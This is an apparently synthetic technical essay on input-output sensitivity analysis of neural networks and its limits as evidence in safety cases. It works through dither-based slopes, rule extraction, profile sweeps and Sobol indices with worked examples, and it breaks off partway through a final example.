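# Explaining Neural Networks by Input-Output Sensitivity Analysis, and Its Limits as Safety Evidence

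## What is being explained, and for whom

In sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one or more of a system's inputs and records how the output responds. *Explanation from Neural Networks*, Corbett-Clark's Oxford doctoral thesis (1998), describes an early use on an artificial neural network: in 1988 Saito and Nakano switched single symptoms on and off in a network for medical diagnosis and measured the effect of each on the output. The method requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it works on any network that someone can run. For the same reason, safety engineers have doubted how much it can prove. Networks are attractive for medical, industrial and military equipment, but somebody has to show that such equipment is safe before it goes into use.

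### A function with no description attached

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) represents a trained network as a function $b: \mathcal{X}^m \to \mathcal{Y}$. It takes $m$ input features, such as a patient's test results or readings from an aircraft engine, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or the label "faulty".

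The simplest common kind of neural network is the feed-forward network, in which signals run from the inputs to the output without loops. It is made of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Units that receive the same incoming signals form a layer, and a layer between the inputs and the output is called a hidden layer. Training adjusts the weights and constants, usually in many small steps, until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples.

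A very small network fits on one line. Suppose that two sensors report the position of the same valve, from 0 for closed to 1 for open, and that the network should raise an alarm when they disagree. Call the readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output $y$, with an alarm whenever $y$ exceeds 0.5:

$$h_1=\sigma(10x_1+10x_2-5),\quad h_2=\sigma(10x_1+10x_2-15),\quad y=\sigma(10h_1-10h_2-5)$$

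Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, the most common activation function in the networks of the 1990s, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. These weights are hand-picked, and training would produce much untidier ones. The network correctly outputs about 0.007 when both sensors read 0 or both read 1, and about 0.992 when one reads 0 and the other 1.

Those nine numbers contain no reference to valves or disagreement. With only nine, a patient reader can still work out what they do, but real networks have far more. Corbett-Clark reports a 1997 experiment on a network for recognising certain boundaries in DNA sequences, which had 1,220 weights before pruning. As Barakat and Diederich note in a 2005 paper on rule extraction, what a network has learned lies in its architecture and activation functions as well as its weights, so an explanation has to put their combined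 effect into a form people can follow.

This is why engineers call neural networks black boxes. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, quotes a definition of a black box as something an observer knows by its inputs and outputs, with no knowledge of its internal workings. However, nothing in a neural network is literally hidden, since a developer can print out every weight. MIRI also quotes a remark that a system can be open to inspection and still be too complicated for the inspection to help.

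The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are clearer when applied to the analysis than to the network, since the same network can undergo both kinds. Black-box analysis uses only inputs and outputs, while white-box analysis uses the weights, the structure or the internal activity. Access to the inside of a network does not guarantee an explanation. In an old example of white-box analysis, Sejnowski and Rosenberg studied NETtalk, a network that converted English text into speech. They grouped the average activity of its 80 hidden units by letter and sound, and found that vowels and consonants separated completely. Corbett-Clark points out that this still did not explain why the network produced any given output.

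### Reading the weights or questioning the network

By the mid-1990s researchers had published many methods for turning a trained network into something readable, usually a set of if-then rules. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed a taxonomy of these methods with five criteria, including the quality of the rules and the computation needed to extract them. The most relevant criterion here is translucency, the degree to which a method examines the network's internals. It divides the methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic ones, a grouping the systematic review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) still uses.

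A decompositional method derives a rule for each hidden and output unit from that unit's weights, then combines these rules into one set for the whole network. In the valve network, $h_1$ comes on when the two readings add up to more than 0.5, and $h_2$ comes on when they add up to more than 1.5. The output is high when $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off, so the alarm sounds when the sum is between about 0.5 and 1.5.

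A pedagogical method works from the network's outputs without taking the network apart. An analyst might submit the four combinations of fully open and fully closed, see that two of them set off the alarm, and write down the rule that the alarm sounds when exactly one sensor reads "open". Each input submitted to record the network's output is called a query.

The rule from the weights and the rule from the four queries both fit all four queries, but they predict different outputs for a half-open valve. If both sensors correctly read 0.5, the sum is 1 and the output is 0.992, which is an alarm even though the sensors agree. Only the rule from the weights predicts this alarm. A fifth query in the middle of the range would have exposed the fault, but the analyst would have had to think of it.

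The example favors the decompositional method, because the weights are tidy and there are only two hidden units. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, notes that the basic search for rules at a unit grows exponentially with the number of inputs to that unit. Corbett-Clark's more basic objection is that most decompositional methods replace the smooth activation function with an abrupt step, and some alter the weights too. These changes have unknown effects on what the network computes, so the finished rules may describe a somewhat different network from the one in use, whereas a pedagogical method at least records the real network's answers.

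Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. One of them, DEDEC, first examines the weights to find out which inputs an output depends on, and then learns rules from the network's outputs. The boundary between categories is blurry (Corbett-Clark classifies DEDEC as pedagogical), but from here on this report uses "pedagogical" only for strictly black-box methods.

In "pedagogical" rule extraction, the network is the teacher and the pupil is a second learning program, not a person. The program receives inputs labelled with the network's outputs and produces rules that reproduce those outputs. The idea goes back to *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994), which treated rule extraction as a learning problem and took advantage of how easy a network is to query. According to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), Craven and Shavlik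 introduced the approach and Andrews and colleagues named it. Barakat and Diederich offer "learning-based" as a synonym, which is less confusing. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Iqbal, 2011) instead describes the network as an oracle that the analyst can consult but not see inside. Because the procedure uses only the network's outputs, it also works on other kinds of classifier.

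Sensitivity analysis fits this scheme a little awkwardly, since it need not produce rules. It usually produces numbers or graphs that show how strongly, and in which direction, the output changes with each input. Corbett-Clark gives it a category of its own. Guidotti and colleagues place it under "inspection", their term for methods that produce a picture of a model's behaviour without building a readable substitute for the model. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2003 paper from the University of York, use it as their example of a pedagogical approach. These classifications rest on different criteria. Sensitivity analysis is separate from rule extraction when methods are sorted by what they produce, but it belongs with the pedagogical methods when they are sorted by the information they use, because the analyst works only from queries and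 answers. For a safety argument, the second criterion is the important one because it determines what the evidence can show.

### Influence, function and safety

Someone who asks for an explanation of a network may be asking any of three questions, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The narrowest question is which inputs matter for one particular output. Suppose the valve sensors read 1 and 0 and the alarm is on. Lowering the first reading to 0 turns the alarm off, and so does raising the second to 1, so both inputs matter. This finding covers only this pair of readings. When both sensors read 0, raising the second to 1 turns the alarm on instead of off. Guidotti and colleagues call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for a single outcome without explaining the rest of the model's logic.

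A global explanation has to describe the function the network computes over its whole input range. "The alarm sounds when the readings add up to between 0.5 and 1.5" does this. "The alarm sounds when the sensors disagree" is a wrong description of this network, although it is what the designer wanted. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, shows why the difference matters. Let $h(x)$ be the desired function, $f_N(x)$ the function the network computes and $f_R(x)$ the function the extracted rules compute. On any input where the network errs, $f_N(x)$ differs from $h(x)$, so the rules cannot match both. Somebody who only wants a good classifier should prefer rules that match $h$. Zhou argues that for somebody who wants to understand the network, rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable, because they no longer describe how it works. A safety engineer needs to understand the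 network, and most of all to see its errors.

A description of the network cannot by itself establish whether the function is safe. Safety engineers start from hazards, which are system states that could lead to harm. If the valve alarm only calls a technician, a false alarm at half-open means an unnecessary walk across the plant. If the same output also triggers a switch that shuts down a cooling pump, a false alarm may create a hazard. The network also misses some disagreements between readings. With readings of 0 and 0.4, its output is about 0.09, so no alarm sounds. How much that matters depends on what flows through the valve.

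According to Diederich, rule extraction gives an engineer something to compare with a specification, which is "about half-way to software verification", but it does not prove that the network behaves as specified. MIRI quotes John Fox, who warned in 1993 that even formal proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of use.

Two medical cases that Corbett-Clark reviews show that knowing how each input influences a network's output is not enough to judge whether the network is right. In Saito and Nakano's diagnostic network, the measured effects of the symptoms agreed with those that doctors used. This is reassuring, but the symptoms were changed one at a time, so the result does not show how the network handles unusual combinations. Baxt ran a similar analysis on a network for diagnosing heart attacks and found relationships that often made little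 clinical sense, although the network was highly accurate. Sensitivities that look odd therefore do not show that a network is wrong.

### The developer and the assessor

People want explanations of networks for different purposes. Corbett-Clark mentions a refused credit applicant's legal right to a reason. Guidotti and colleagues list decision-makers, scientists, data scientists, and compliance and safety engineers, and note that only a few of the methods they survey take the user's expertise into account. The credit applicant needs the reason for one decision, but an explanation used in safety work has to cover situations that have not happened yet and convince someone who did not build the system.

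A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Defence Standard 00-55, the British military standard that Kurd and Kelly cite, calls for "a well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence" that the software meets its safety requirements. When Kurd and Kelly wrote, neural networks in safety-related systems had mostly advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for them.

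Kurd and Kelly judged that sensitivity analysis alone would not be enough to support the claim that a network computes the right function, because it treats the network as a black box.

The developer and the assessor both have a stake in whether the explanations are right. The developer builds the network, chooses which inputs to vary, runs the queries, and perhaps fits rules to the outputs and checks how well they match the network. The assessor then judges whether the results support the safety case's claims. A developer can usually query the network at will, while an assessor may have only the records that the developer hands over. Guidotti and colleagues note that the literature hardly discusses this difference in access. That difference affects what an assessor has to ask for, because a table of sensitivities means little without the ranges the developer covered and the values at which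 the other inputs were held.

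## Measuring the effect of a small change in one input

Kurd and Kelly cite *Neural Nets Tell Why* (1991) for sensitivity analysis, an article by Casimir Klimasauskas in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Klimasauskas, who had founded a company that sold neural network software, included a complete C program for readers to try.

### Raising and lowering an input

The analyst starts with a single case, such as one loan application, and holds every input except the first at its value for that case. The analyst raises the first input by a small amount, which Klimasauskas calls the dither, and records the outputs, then lowers the input to the same amount below its original value and records them again. The sensitivity of an output to the input is the difference between its two recorded values, divided by twice the dither, which is the total change in the input. The analyst then restores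 the first input and repeats the procedure with each of the others in turn, so this is a one-at-a-time analysis.

For output $y_k$, input $x_i$ and dither $d$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{ki}=\frac{y_k(x_1,\dots,x_i+d,\dots,x_N)-y_k(x_1,\dots,x_i-d,\dots,x_N)}{2d}$$

For $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs, the results form an $M$ by $N$ matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input. Filling it takes $2N$ queries, since each query returns every output. Comparing only the raised input with the original case takes $N+1$ queries, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes.

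Mathematicians call the formula a central difference. On a graph of the output against $x_i$, it is the slope of the straight line through two points, one on each side of the original value. The partial derivative $\partial y_k/\partial x_i$ is the slope of the curve itself at the original value, and the central difference approaches it as the dither shrinks towards zero. For a smooth function, a Taylor expansion shows how far apart the two are:

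$$S_{ki}=\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}+\frac{d^2}{6}\,\frac{\partial^3 y_k}{\partial x_i^3}+\dots$$

Halving a small dither therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. The one-sided version takes less computation, but its leading error is proportional to $d$, so halving the dither only halves that error.

### A refused loan

Klimasauskas's first example is an imaginary network that rates applicants for credit. An output below 0.5 means refusal, and the current applicant scores 0.30. He lists what happens to the output when one item on the application changes:

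| Change to the application | New output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Renting changed to owning | 0.31 | +0.01 |

The total change in each of the first two items is 20%, or 0.20, so the sensitivities are

$$S_{\text{income}}=\frac{0.60-0.15}{0.20}=2.25,\qquad S_{\text{expenses}}=\frac{0.25-0.40}{0.20}=-0.75$$

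Near this applicant's figures, a 1% increase in income raises the output by about 0.02, and a 1% increase in expenses lowers it by a little under 0.01. A given percentage change in income has three times as large an effect as the same percentage change in expenses.

Klimasauskas concludes that the main reason for the refusal is low income, with high expenses as a possible secondary reason. The results support a slightly narrower conclusion. One query shows directly that this applicant would have passed with 10% more income and everything else unchanged, which is useful to tell a refused applicant. But the ranking of income above expenses depends on measuring both in percentages. If the applicant earns \$30,000 and spends \$10,000, then 10% is \$3,000 of income but only \$1,000 of expenses, and the two have the same effect on the output per dollar.

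He also suggests, by extrapolation, that cutting expenses by 20 to 30% might be enough for acceptance. A 10% cut added 0.10, so if the output kept rising at that rate, a 20% cut would bring it to 0.50. But the averaged sensitivity of −0.75 predicts 0.45, which is still a refusal. One more query, with expenses cut by 20%, would show the actual output.

These results apply only to this applicant. Klimasauskas stresses that each input's effect depends on the current values, and that for another applicant the most important factor might be whether they rent or own.

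### An important input with a sensitivity near zero

Klimasauskas's second example is a real network with printed weights, so anyone can check the results. It has three inputs, five hidden units and two outputs, with additional direct links from the inputs to the outputs. Every hidden and output unit uses the logistic function $\sigma$. He trained the network on 36 examples of an invented rule. Output 1 should be 1 when input 2 is between 0.3 and 0.7, whatever the value of input 1. When input 2 is above 0.7, output 1 should be 1 only if input 1 is above 0.5. Everywhere else it should be 0. Input 3 is noise, and output 2 is the opposite of output 1.

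Now hold input 2 at 0.9 and input 3 at 0.5, where the right answer depends entirely on input 1. With these values in place, the printed weights reduce to $y=\sigma(z)$ for output 1, where

$$z=46.298x_1-23.286-21.351h_1+20.866h_2-26.287h_3+1.304h_4+8.782h_5$$

and the hidden units are

$$\begin{aligned}h_1&=\sigma(3.830x_1-12.660), & h_2&=\sigma(0.270-15.446x_1),\\ h_3&=\sigma(2.332x_1-14.105), & h_4&=\sigma(-3.519x_1-4.480),\\ h_5&=\sigma(-10.058x_1-1.466)\end{aligned}$$

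A dither of 0.05 gives these results:

| Input 1 | Output with input 1 lowered | Output with input 1 raised | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00002 | 0.00101 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.0831 | 0.8997 | 8.17 |

The second sensitivity is more than 800 times the first, for the same input to the same network. Klimasauskas's program prints a dash in place of any sensitivity smaller than 0.1, so the first result would look like no effect. Yet raising input 1 from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the network's output from 0.0001 to 0.99.

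The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Its slope is $y(1-y)$, so the derivative of the output is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1}=y(1-y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_1}$$

The second factor, which measures how fast the weighted sum $z$ responds to input 1, is similar in the two cases, at about 41 when input 1 is 0.3 and about 46 when it is 0.5. But $y(1-y)$ is about 0.00012 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. At 0.3, $z$ still responds to input 1, but the output barely changes because the output curve is nearly flat there.

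Sensitivity also depends on the other inputs. With input 1 still at 0.5, lowering input 2 from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the sensitivity to input 1 from about 8 to about −0.01. This is correct because the rule does not depend on input 1 in that band. Klimasauskas makes the same point with made-up figures for his own willingness to buy software. At \$500, a higher price makes him less likely to buy a package for learning about neural networks, but more likely to buy one for building a product, because he associates cheap tools with wasted effort. He warns that an input with no effect in one case may have a very large effect in combination with other values.

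A non-zero sensitivity can mislead as well. With inputs 1, 2 and 3 at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the sensitivity to input 3 is about −0.10. That is small compared with 8.17, but it is ten times the sensitivity to input 1 at 0.3, even though input 3 is noise. Klimasauskas found that at the borders between 0 and 1 his network was somewhat sensitive to every input, although only one input matters at each border of the rule. He attributes this to the training method, which builds the function out of overlapping humps and leaves the borders lumpy. This sensitivity is a real property of the network and worth a safety engineer's knowing about, even though it gives no information about the rule the network was supposed to learn.

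Later methods try to fix the near-zero problem. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, use a single logistic curve to show that an estimated slope can approach zero even when the output depends only on that input. Their method, GEEX, estimates slopes from queries at many points along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, and adds up the effects. Given enough queries, the total approaches the difference between the outputs at the two ends. In Klimasauskas's network, with the other inputs held fixed, this would credit input 1 with almost the whole output when input 1 is 0.7 and its reference value is 0. If input 1 were 0.3 with the same reference value, the credit would still be close to zero, because the output is close to zero at both ends. Changing the reference value to 1 would make the credit about −1. The analyst therefore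 has to choose a reference value instead of a dither.

### Choosing the change

**Size of the dither.** Klimasauskas's program uses a dither of 0.01. The following table shows what other choices do to the sensitivity to input 1, again with input 2 at 0.9 and input 3 at 0.5:

| Dither | Input 1 at 0.3 | Input 1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0.0049 | 11.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0051 | 11.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.0099 | 8.17 |
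| 0.3 | 1.65 | 1.67 |

A dither of 0.05 doubles the first figure and reduces the second by more than a quarter. At 0.3 the two cases are almost indistinguishable, because both pairs of queries now straddle the border. The large dither still shows that input 1 matters, but not where. When small changes to all the inputs have little effect, Klimasauskas recommends enlarging the dither until the output changes significantly. He adds that the size needed is a rough guide to confidence, because the network's conclusion is less secure if a tiny change moves the output a long way.

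A very small dither causes a different problem, because computers store numbers to limited precision and subtracting two nearly equal outputs leaves mostly rounding error. Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, model the total error of a central difference as

$$E(d)\approx a\,d^2+b\,\frac{\varepsilon_m}{d}$$

where $\varepsilon_m$ is the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can store, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the function. The first term grows with the dither and the second shrinks, so a graph of the error is V-shaped, and the best dither is proportional to the cube root of $\varepsilon_m$. Their measurements on an untrained network followed this pattern. In BF16, a 16-bit number format popular in deep learning, the best step was about 0.3, which was comparable to the whole input range and therefore useless.

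Rounding the recorded outputs can cause the same problem. Suppose an assessor has only outputs rounded to two decimals. With input 1 at 0.3 and a dither of 0.05, both recorded outputs are 0.00, so the calculated sensitivity is exactly zero. With input 1 at 0.5 and a dither of 0.001, rounding alone can shift the result by as much as 5, when the true sensitivity is 11.5. Random variation in the output has a similar effect. *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration* (2026) notes that smaller changes to the input make the estimated slope more variable.

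Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue that people usually want to know what a change of a definite size would do, such as an extra kilogram of body weight. They recommend reporting the change in output for that step without dividing it by the step size, because readers tend to multiply a slope by the step they have in mind, which can be badly wrong on a curved function. In the credit example, a sensitivity of 2.25 predicts an output of 0.525 after a 10% rise in income, but the query returned 0.60.

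Large steps risk moving an input outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on values between −5 and 5, and then measured the effect of adding 1 to each value. The results became irregular for starting values above 4. They advise against using such results to interpret the model. That seems too strict for safety engineers, because faulty sensors do produce values outside the training range, and engineers need to know how the network responds to them. They should record which results come from outside that range.

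**Raw or preprocessed inputs.** Developers often transform data before it enters a network. If the network receives the logarithm of income, a 10% rise adds about 0.095 to that input for every applicant. If it receives income divided by 100,000, the same rise adds more for a rich applicant than for a poor one. Klimasauskas advises changing the raw data and then applying the usual preprocessing, so that the result describes a change that could happen to a person or a sensor.

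*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) recommends normalising the inputs, or putting them on a common scale, because a slope otherwise depends on the units. The two pieces of advice are compatible. If preprocessing only shifts an input and divides it by its standard deviation, multiplying the raw slope by that standard deviation gives the normalised slope. If preprocessing takes a logarithm, the conversion factor varies from case to case.

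Another way to remove the units is to divide the percentage change in the output by the percentage change in the input, or, for small changes, to compute $(x_i/y_k)\,\partial y_k/\partial x_i$. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), on models of biochemical reactions, notes that rescaling the inputs or outputs leaves this relative sensitivity unchanged. In Klimasauskas's network, input 1 scores about 12 at both 0.3 and 0.5, so the measure detects the input's influence even where the curve is flat. It can also make trivial changes look large. For example, an output that still means a firm "no" grows by 8% when it rises from 0.00012 to 0.00013.

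Klimasauskas's program computes one slope for a rise in the input and one for a fall, then averages them, which gives the same number as the central difference. He suggests that reporting the two slopes separately might be an improvement. For the credit applicant, the slope for income is 3.0 upwards and 1.5 downwards, so the average of 2.25 understates the effect of a rise and overstates the effect of a fall.

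Averaging can even cancel an effect completely. In the valve network from the previous section, the output is 0.992, a false alarm, when both sensors read 0.5. Moving the first reading to either 0 or 1 lowers the output to about 0.50. The central difference is therefore zero, although both moves take the output from a clear alarm to the borderline between alarm and no alarm.

**Categorical inputs.** An input with separate categories can't be changed by a small amount, so the analyst switches it from one category to another and reports the change in the output, as Klimasauskas did when he changed renting to owning. With more than two categories, the result depends on which ones the analyst compares. Scholbeck and colleagues write that analysts commonly set the input to a fixed reference category and then to each of the others, so both cases in a comparison may be ones that never occurred.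 They prefer to start from the observed category, which leaves only one artificial case in each comparison. Even that case may be implausible, such as a tenant who becomes an owner with no change in monthly expenses.

### The same slopes from the weights

An analyst who has the weights can calculate the partial derivative exactly, without dither, by using the chain rule, which is the rule for differentiating a function inside another function. The derivative across a link between units is the link's weight. The derivative across a unit is the slope of its activation function at its current input. To get the sensitivity, the analyst multiplies these derivatives along each path from the input to the output, then adds the products. The exact figures of 0.0049 and 11.5 above come from this calculation.

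NeuralSens, a package for the statistical language R by Pizarroso and colleagues, does this for feed-forward networks. It needs the weights, the number of units in each layer, and the activation functions with their derivatives. In one test, its developers trained a network with ten hidden units on data from the formula

$$Y=X_1^2-0.5X_2+0.1\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and gave the network a third input that had no effect on $Y$. The true slope for $X_2$ is −0.5 everywhere, and the sensitivities averaged −0.486 with little spread. For the irrelevant input they stayed close to zero. The true slope for $X_1$ is $2X_1$, which is positive for some cases and negative for others. Its sensitivities averaged only −0.005, but their standard deviation was 1.95, the largest of the three.

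Pizarroso and colleagues then trained 50 networks at each of three sizes, with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units. Once the networks had enough units to predict well, their sensitivities hardly varied, despite different starting weights. This makes sense because a derivative describes the function, not the particular weights that produce it. The developers also claim that any sufficiently accurate network will have the same derivatives. That does not follow in general, because two curves can stay very close together while one has small, steep ripples.

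For networks with many inputs, computing the slopes from the inside also takes far less computation. Software does this with automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every elementary operation in a program. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), this typically takes two to four times as much computation as running the function once, however many inputs there are. Nudging each pixel of a 100-by-100 image up and down instead takes 20,000 queries.

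Dithering is still useful for models with no informative derivative. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that a decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is zero at most points, but a large enough step crosses into a different branch and changes the output. Dithering can also catch mistakes in the supposedly exact method. Mikulski and Uhl found that a common shortcut for differentiating a whole batch of cases at once gives wrong answers without warning when the network mixes information between cases, because it adds together one input's effects on every output in the batch. Changing one input of one case while keeping the rest of the batch fixed would expose the error.

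A developer with the weights (white-box access) and an assessor who can only query the model (black-box access) should therefore get matching figures if the dither is small and the outputs are precise. Using the weights removes the error that comes from the dither, but the exact derivative still gives the function's slope at only one point. For input 1 at 0.3, the exact derivative is 0.0049, which makes the input look even less important than the 0.0099 from the queries does.

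## Covering the whole range of inputs

To learn how an input affects the output across its whole range, an analyst has to query the model at points far from the original case. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how they handle the other inputs.

### Sweeping one input

Sovan Lek and colleagues introduced the profile method in ecology in 1996. The analyst moves one input across its whole range in small steps and plots the output, while holding every other input at a fixed value, such as its minimum. A package guide on CRAN, the main archive for the language R, describes repeating the sweep with the other inputs held at successively higher quantiles, such as the 20th percentile, up to their maximums. This produces a small family of curves for each input.

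If Klimasauskas's network has learned its rule, the curve for input 1 stays near 0 when input 2 is 0.1 and near 1 when input 2 is 0.5. When input 2 is 0.9, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 about halfway along. The three curves show where input 1 affects the output and that this effect depends on input 2.

*Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy* (Franceschini, Gandola and colleagues, 2018) used the method on a network that predicts whether a small freshwater fish lives at a given site in north-eastern Italy. The network's 22 inputs were 20 measurements of the river and the predicted presence of two other species. With 50 steps per input and five settings of the other inputs, the method takes about 250 queries per input, or about 5,500 for all 22. The network's output rose with the predicted presence of each of the other two species. *Learning from methylomes*, a study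 of DNA in poplar trees, used a finer version that combined 99 values of each input with 99 settings of the rest, which makes 9,801 queries per input. More recently, *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation of Cinnamomum tamala essential oil using response surface methodology* (Jon, Shourove and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a four-input network that predicts the oil yield of bay leaves.

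The profile method raises the other inputs together, from all low to all high, so the analyst never sees what happens when one is high and another is low. For example, in the function $x_1(x_2-x_3)$, $x_1$ affects the output whenever $x_2$ and $x_3$ differ. But if all three inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal whenever they are at the same quantile, so every curve the method produces for $x_1$ is flat.

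Taking the other inputs from real records avoids this. Pizarroso and colleagues describe individual conditional expectation curves, which show how the output changes as one input varies, with one curve for each record in the training data. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. In the example, the curves for $x_1$ slope up for some records and down for others, so their average can be flat. An analyst who plots only the average would again conclude that $x_1$ does nothing.

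Input perturbation also uses real records, but replaces the sweep with noise. The analyst adds a random amount to one input in every record, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and measures how much the network's error grows. Franceschini and colleagues scaled their inputs to run from 0 to 1 and added noise between −0.3 and 0.3. The two other species were the most influential inputs, ahead of every measurement of the river. Because the method measures error, it requires the correct answers as well as the network's outputs. The results also depend on the amount of noise, just as a sensitivity depends on the dither.

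In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on data about where brown trout spawn. They preferred partial derivatives, which gave the most complete results, and placed the profile method second. Perturbation ranked the inputs well but was unstable.

### A sphere inside a cube

A profile, like a dither, moves one input at a time away from a base case. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a geometric argument against this practice, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) sets out the argument in full.

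If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations of $n$ inputs form an $n$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, which is a square for two inputs and an ordinary cube for three. If the base case is at the centre, moving a single input as far as it will go reaches a point ½ away, so every one-at-a-time query lies within a sphere of radius ½ that touches the faces of the cube. The corners are $\sqrt{n}/2$ from the centre, which for ten inputs is 1.58, more than three times the sphere's radius.

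The volume of an $n$-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ is $c_n r^n$, where $c_2=\pi$ and each later even-numbered constant follows from the rule $c_n=(2\pi/n)\,c_{n-2}$. This gives

$$c_4=\frac{\pi^2}{2},\quad c_6=\frac{\pi^3}{6},\quad c_8=\frac{\pi^4}{24},\quad c_{10}=\frac{\pi^5}{120}\approx 2.55$$

The cube has a volume of 1, so with ten inputs the sphere fills

$$c_{10}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\frac{2.55}{1024}\approx 0.0025$$

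or 0.25% of it. The same calculation gives 79% for two inputs and 52% for three.

A summary for general readers, UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), concludes that a typical analysis with ten inputs leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. However, no finite set of queries fills any volume, however well the analyst spreads it out, and exploring a small volume can still reveal a lot about the function. If the function is a sum of separate effects, $g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_n(x_n)$, then one full sweep of each input determines the output everywhere, including the corners. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception only for linear models, but with full sweeps the exception extends to any additive model.

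The argument therefore matters when inputs interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Neural networks can easily represent interactions, but one-at-a-time queries from a single base case can't reveal whether a particular network has them. In the valve network, such queries from the centre never produce an output below about 0.50. An analyst who made only these queries would never see the alarm clearly off, which happens when both sensors read 0 or both read 1.

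Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) report in *sensobol* that most studies still favour local or one-at-a-time analysis. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons. Modellers trust their base case and don't like to stray far from it. When they change only one input, they know what caused any change in the output. Changing many inputs at once is also more likely to crash a simulation, though Saltelli and colleagues consider this an advantage because it exposes errors in the model. Neural networks lack this safeguard because they usually return a normal-looking output for any numbers they are given.

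Laboratory scientists have long dealt with the same problem by changing several factors together. The bay-leaf data came from 30 extractions planned this way. Sixteen covered every combination of high and low values for the four factors, eight changed one factor at a time, and six repeated the centre point. But the number of high-low combinations doubles with each added factor, reaching 1,024 for ten factors.

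### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their ranges. In its most common form, the analyst divides the output's variance among the inputs. The shares are the Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Write $V$ for a variance, $E$ for an average, $Y$ for the output and $X_i$ for input $i$. The first-order index is

$$S_i=\frac{V\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{V(Y)}$$

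Puy and colleagues explain the numerator with a scatterplot of the outputs of many queries against input $i$. They cut the plot into narrow vertical strips and mark the average output in each. If these averages vary a lot, the input has a large effect on its own. The index is also the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if the analyst fixed that input.

The total-order index includes the input's interactions:

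$$T_i=\frac{E\big[V(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{V(Y)}$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $i$. The analyst calculates the variance that input $i$ causes when those are fixed, then averages it over their possible settings. When inputs vary independently, $T_i$ is never smaller than $S_i$, and the difference is the share of variance due to input $i$'s interactions with other inputs. A full breakdown would have a term for every combination of inputs, and Puy and colleagues count 1,023 terms for ten inputs. Most analysts use only the two indices for each input.

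The function $f=x_1x_2$, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1, shows why a sensitivity analysis needs to vary inputs together. If the analysis starts at the centre, where both inputs are 0, and changes one input at a time, the other input stays at 0. The output therefore stays at 0, and the analysis finds no effect from either input.

For the first-order index, fix $x_1$ and average over $x_2$. The average of $x_2$ is 0, so $E[f\mid x_1]=0$ for every $x_1$, and $S_1=0$. For the total-order index, the variance of each input is ⅓, so the variance of the output is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9. With $x_2$ fixed, the variance that remains is $x_2^2/3$, and its average is also 1/9. Hence

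$$S_1=S_2=0,\qquad T_1=T_2=\frac{1/9}{1/9}=1$$

All the variance comes from the interaction.

These numbers belong to the ranges as much as to the function. If both inputs run from 0 to 1 instead, the first-order indices of the same product become 3/7 and the total-order indices 4/7. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, seem to have overlooked this. They tested two software packages on

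$$Y=3X_1^2+X_2X_3-2X_4$$

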